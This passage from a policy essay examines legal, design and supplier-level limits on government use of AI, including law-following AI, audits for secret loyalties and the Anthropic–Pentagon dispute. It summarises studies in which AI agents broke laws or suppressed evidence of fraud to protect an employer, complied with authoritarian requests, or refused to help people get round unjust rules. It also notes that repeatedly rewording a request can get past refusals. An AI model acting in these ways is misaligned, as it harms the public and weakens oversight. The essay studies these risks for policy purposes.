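A right to damages would let people enforce limits even if no inspector did. Americans can sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, but the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue federal ones. Under FISA, victims of illegal surveillance are entitled to at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more. In 2012, however, a federal appeals court threw out an award to two lawyers who had sued over warrantless wiretapping, because this provision does not let people sue the government. If Congress changed that, illegally monitoring a million people would cost the government at least $1 billion. Victims would have to find out first, so the law would also need to make agencies notify them once secrecy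 was no longer necessary. A ruler might not mind paying with taxpayers' money, though payments that large would be difficult to hide.

Officials who refuse illegal orders have some legal protection, but other officials have to enforce it. In 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates their complaints, and for months the board that rules on them had too few members to decide cases. Congress could let these employees take their complaints straight to an ordinary court, and could extend the protection to contractors who maintain government AI. A manager could still avoid a refusal by giving the job to software. The protection would therefore work best alongside a rule that certain acts, such as detaining someone or stopping their benefits, need the signature of an official who is free to refuse.

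### Leaders who ignore the law and rivals who have none

A president can veto any of these laws, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters of limits therefore often attach them to bills that the government needs. Basumallik and colleagues call the defence act one of the few that Congress must pass every year. Trump vetoed that year's act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Congress can also put pressure on individual officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how the Senate committee's bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But attaching provisions to a bill that must pass can also extend a ruler's powers, as campaigners against renewing Section 702 in the defence bill fear.

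A president can also reinterpret a law instead of vetoing it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives presidents 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit. Its lawyers argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. A president with automated forces could make that argument about almost any war, so limits written for human armies may need new definitions before machines replace soldiers.

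Even a law that a ruler ignores can help other people resist. A precise statute can give a general or a clerk grounds for refusal as clear as those German officials had against Wolfgang Kapp in 1920. It also lets each of them expect colleagues to agree. This effect shrinks as the government replaces such people with AI. That is a strong reason to pass limits early and to include rules that keep some of these people in their jobs.

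The objection about foreign rivals applies to some proposals much more than others. Even the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) argues that the United States must field military AI quickly because China and Russia are doing so. Hegseth went further in January 2026, writing that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A weapon that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, particularly when defending a ship against missiles. But requiring a warrant to buy Americans' location data does not help China's army, nor does paying damages to people the government spied on illegally. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would leave agencies free to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad.

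Where military speed matters, rivals can sometimes accept the same limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no means of verification, and both countries had their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. They have much less reason to agree to limits that would slow their drones. A country could still allow fast autonomous weapons against foreign forces and forbid their use at home, but the law would have to require different hardware or outside authorisation for each use, to stop a ruler from using the same weapons against the population.

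### After the Church Committee

The United States has tried to bring a powerful surveillance state under legal control before. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, that the National Security Agency had obtained copies of millions of telegrams, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get a special court's approval to wiretap suspected spies inside the country. The attorney general also restricted the FBI's investigations of political groups.

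These rules did not make the agencies lose wars or stop catching spies, and no known campaign on the scale of the FBI's old one against domestic political movements followed in the next two decades. This is moderately good evidence that legal limits can work, but not proof. The FBI had already officially ended its campaign in 1971, after burglars stole its files and gave them to newspapers, and the end of the Cold War reduced the pressure to spy.

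The system did much worse in an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretapping without the FISA court's approval. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. Congress did not punish anyone, and in 2008 it legalised much of the practice through Section 702. As the Foundation for American Innovation notes, the court that approves the programme each year hears only from the government and has never rejected a certification outright. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of foreign intelligence data, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020.

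Even then, rules made a difference. After the FBI tightened its procedures, its searches for Americans in the Section 702 data fell from nearly three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, according to the intelligence agencies. The counting method changed somewhat over the period, but not enough to explain such a large fall. Much of the improvement came from simple requirements, such as making staff opt in to searching these data and having lawyers approve large batches of searches.

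The law had also mattered while the original programme was still secret. In March 2004 the Justice Department concluded that part of it was illegal and refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway. The acting attorney general, James Comey, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, and several colleagues prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change the programme. Their threat worked because he needed them and because a mass resignation would have exposed the dispute months before an election. A president with AI to run the surveillance and draft the legal opinions would need fewer such officials, and could fill the remaining posts with lawyers unlikely to object.

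## Limits set by AI design and by suppliers

Bush changed his wiretapping programme in 2004 because officials he needed were about to resign. If AI did such officials' work, it would refuse an illegal order only if its designers had made it do so or its supplier had insisted on limits. Both approaches would give AI companies some of the power that officials have now, so somebody would have to restrain the companies too.

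### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design proposal. Under it, the law would require AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The agents would otherwise stay loyal to their users and carry out legal orders that many people might find wrong.

They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. A president who can classify evidence and pardon accomplices often risks little by breaking the law, so a president's henchman would have few reasons to obey it.

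O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect. He forges a doctor's note, so the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the statute that allows such suits covers only "persons", the staff acted on a forged note, and the state itself may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to prevent the act instead of relying on compensation.

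Earlier proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, which makes it practical to cover far more law. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require AI agents to obey every law, because obeying the Constitution matters much more than never jaywalking. They would bar agents that do not reliably follow the law from sensitive government work, much as the FBI does not hire convicted felons. Courts could also set aside directives such agents issued, and Congress could require government AI agents to run on chips that reject uncertified systems.

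An AI agent that always followed the law could still do harm that the law allows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when people do them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer may read a stranger's public posts, and an agent that read everybody's posts every day might not break any law either. Where government agencies may buy location data without a warrant, a law-following agent would help them use it.

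### Whose reading of the law

An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases before anyone noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. This method should work fairly well for questions that courts often decide, but many rules that bind the executive, especially on war and intelligence, rarely come before a judge.

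The executive's lawyers usually settle those questions. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, a power mostly held by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If agents had to accept the office's opinions, a ruler could appoint a lawyer who would call a plan legal, and every agent would then carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require agents to reject the president's interpretation. This is probably the most important gap in their proposal, because a president's lawyers would have been asked to defend the orders most likely to end a democracy.

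Tying agents to the courts is also risky, because a single district judge could change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that somebody must decide whether agents follow the wording of a statute or its purpose. Human officials disagree about this and so apply a mixture of methods, but a government running one model would apply the same method everywhere. The choice of method could therefore matter more than most judicial appointments.

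A ruler may also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members excluded and stormtroopers in the building, passed an act that let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. No German court stopped the act, and an AI agent that followed the law as it changed would have treated the cabinet's decrees as valid unless it judged the act void. Law-following AI would therefore protect people much better from a ruler who breaks the law than from one who controls the legislature and the courts. It would still force a ruler with that control to change the law first, which takes time and gives opponents some warning.

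Developers could add moral limits to legal ones, so that an agent would refuse an atrocity even if it were legal. O'Keefe and colleagues do not object to this, but they argue that law has more legitimacy than moral limits chosen by unelected developers, because elected legislatures make law and courts can settle disputes about it.

Building obedience to law into citizens' AI can also help a ruler. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A dissident who needs to get round an illegal travel ban could be worse off with a strictly obedient assistant. This is a good reason to impose strict requirements on the government's AI agents and lighter ones on everyone else's. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider rules for government agents more urgent.

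### How current models respond

Current models are far from reliable at following the law. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests of 18 leading models in ten workplace scenarios, each built around a provision of the EU's AI Act or its data protection law. The agents had tools such as email and customer records, and *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* explains that they could finish the job only by breaking the provision. Models acted legally in between 14 and 56 per cent of cases. The original instructions did not tell them to follow EU law, so part of the failure may be that they did not consider which law applied, something a human official would be expected to know.

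AI agents can also put an employer's interests above the law. Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of maximising a company's profit, and in most runs the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. A minister could similarly instruct an agent to protect the government.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost it, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user took power from someone else. They refused 41.3 per cent of requests when the loser was a whole society and 13.8 per cent when it was one person.

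So models usually helped even when a society stood to lose power. But the requests did not mention illegal methods, and taking power from others is often legitimate, as when a party wins an election. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed the results. Refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent across models. This spread is more worrying than the average, because a ruler who can choose among suppliers needs only one capable model that complies.

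In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios, using more clearly authoritarian requests, such as building a system to find and disrupt protest organisers. Claude and GPT resisted every direct request and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. All five did much worse when the authoritarian purpose was apparent only from the software they were asked to work on. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. All five companies have since changed their models.

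A government that runs a model can usually also write the model's standing instructions. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, found that a simple authoritarian instruction made 15 of 17 models express more authoritarian views. The study measured the models' written responses and did not test how agents act, but it suggests that a model's good default behaviour offers little protection once officials control its instructions.

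A model's refusal is also a weaker obstacle than a person's. An official who refuses a request may warn colleagues or call a journalist, but when a model refuses, the person asking can usually try again. If a model refused nine out of ten versions of a request, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting help at least once.

### Rules that developers write

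Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, summarises one passage as saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. The constitution's criteria for legitimacy are whether someone gains power by a fair process, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person acts openly. Martorell and colleagues note that, under OpenAI's rules, its models should not erode civic participation.

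The comparison between an AI model and a soldier is only partly right. An article in Lawfare objects to treating Claude as if it had a person's settled character, past and conscience. A soldier's restraint often comes from ties to the crowd, whereas a model refuses because of its training, which whoever controls it can change. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its mainline models, and the company trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

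In January 2026 Hall argued in his newsletter, *Free Systems*, that nobody outside a company can enforce the constitution it writes for its own AI (republished in part in *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A national constitution restrains a government because courts, legislatures and voters can act when the government ignores it. Anthropic, by contrast, writes Claude's constitution, trains the model on it, judges whether the model complies, and can amend it. Belshaw adds that the document governs the model's behaviour but not the company's decisions.

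The criticism is correct, but publishing the rules still helps. Hall could compare models with their makers' rules only because the makers had published them, and a company that quietly weakened its rules would risk someone noticing. The risk is to the company's reputation, so it works best as a restraint on companies that care about their reputation and hardly at all on one that a government is threatening to ruin.

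### Audits, several suppliers and shared access

Forethought proposes ways to make developers' rules harder to get round, as part of its work on preventing coups. To address secret loyalties, its first concern, independent auditors would look for hidden goals in a model, with access to its internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also see the training code and a record of every change to it, because some ways of inserting a loyalty are much easier to spot there than in the finished model.

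Forethought also proposes making loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. After training, the company would store a digital fingerprint of the model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. This check can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when the fingerprint was made. These controls would have to bind even the chief executive, who is best placed both to order a loyalty and to cancel the audit.

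Companies would log how people use their models and review the logs for signs that someone is repeatedly rewording a request to get a model to comply. Models would also alert independent bodies if someone asked for help with a coup. This would partly make up for the potential whistleblowers governments lose when they replace staff with AI, provided the alerts went to somebody the plotters did not control.

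Forethought also proposes that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's systems have a 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty. If an army buys all its AI from one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that its whole force is compromised. If it buys equally from three, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27 per cent. A coup can succeed with a small part of the army if the rest stands aside, so using several suppliers makes a country safer only if the uncompromised systems would resist.

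Forethought also proposes sharing access to the strongest models, with different groups getting different capabilities. AI that is good at political strategy would go to the public or, if that proved too dangerous, at least to auditors, foreign governments and all political parties. A company's employees and auditors would get tools for AI research, which they could use to look for sophisticated hidden loyalties in AI systems. Hacking tools would go first to the people defending critical systems. Weapons capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would supervise them.

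Finally, governments would publish rules for their own use of AI. These rules would prevent any single person from commanding enough military systems to stage a coup, and would bar government AI from serving partisan interests. The second rule is harder to check than the first, because an agent that explains a new tax credit to voters a month before an election both informs the public and helps the governing party.

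Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It expects contracts to last longer, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. It also considers contracts one of the more practical ways to divide power between companies and governments. A dispute in 2026 tested the expectation that contracts would last longer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

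The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage the systems they provide. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

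Anthropic sued in March in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. The courts disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation for the time being | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| August–September | Lin ruled the designation unlawful (27 August) | Upheld the other designation by 2–1 (25 September) |

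In April the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but said the size of its financial loss was unclear, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by retaliating against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The majority in Washington instead accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

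On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). So one designation is void and the other remains in force.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

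Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government's best argument is the democratic one that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company allowed to forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public wants. Hall sets out a similar case that a country already has elections and laws to decide what officials may do, and that private companies should not supersede them. Another worry is practical, since a commander can't plan around a weapon whose maker might object halfway through a war.

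Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in February that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already legally buy much of the data for such surveillance. Both uses that Anthropic refused could therefore be lawful, so a promise to obey the law did not settle the dispute. Companies can normally decide what they sell and on what terms, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

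The democratic objection is strong against a company that nobody can replace, or one that interferes with particular operations after signing a contract, but much weaker against a company that states its limits in advance and has competitors. It does not justify the designation, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to renew the contract without trying to drive away the supplier's other customers. But it does show why companies should not be the ones to set such limits permanently. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that whether AI may select bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

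The dispute does not count against law-following AI in the same way. A government that asks only for lawful uses has no obvious reason to object to a model that refuses unlawful ones. But it would probably insist on deciding for itself what is lawful, which raises the problem of the president's lawyers again.

### Contracts as a restraint

Forethought was right that the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but the government did not need to because it had other suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said that its safeguards would keep running and that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons, largely by citing existing laws and policies. Those protections may help,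 but they depend heavily on who interprets the law. Hall recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order, but his promise holds only while he runs the company.

Replacing Claude took longer than signing a contract with a new supplier. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, American forces were reportedly still using Claude for intelligence assessments and identifying targets in the Iran campaign after the ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly. This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage, but it also meant the military could keep using Claude during an open conflict with the company. A contract restrains a government only if the supplier can detect a forbidden use and stop it, and both are difficult on a classified network.

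Using several suppliers guards against secret loyalties but makes refusal by any one of them less effective. If each supplier has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous demand and decides independently, four suppliers will all refuse only 24 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the government can give the work to one that accepts. The punishment of Anthropic probably makes the next company less likely to refuse.

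Suppliers could agree on common terms, though competition law might forbid that and a new company could still undercut them. Congress could also require the same conditions in every government AI contract. The government could not then escape the conditions by changing supplier, and elected legislators would have chosen them. How far Congress may go in setting such conditions is one of the unanswered legal questions that O'Keefe and colleagues list.
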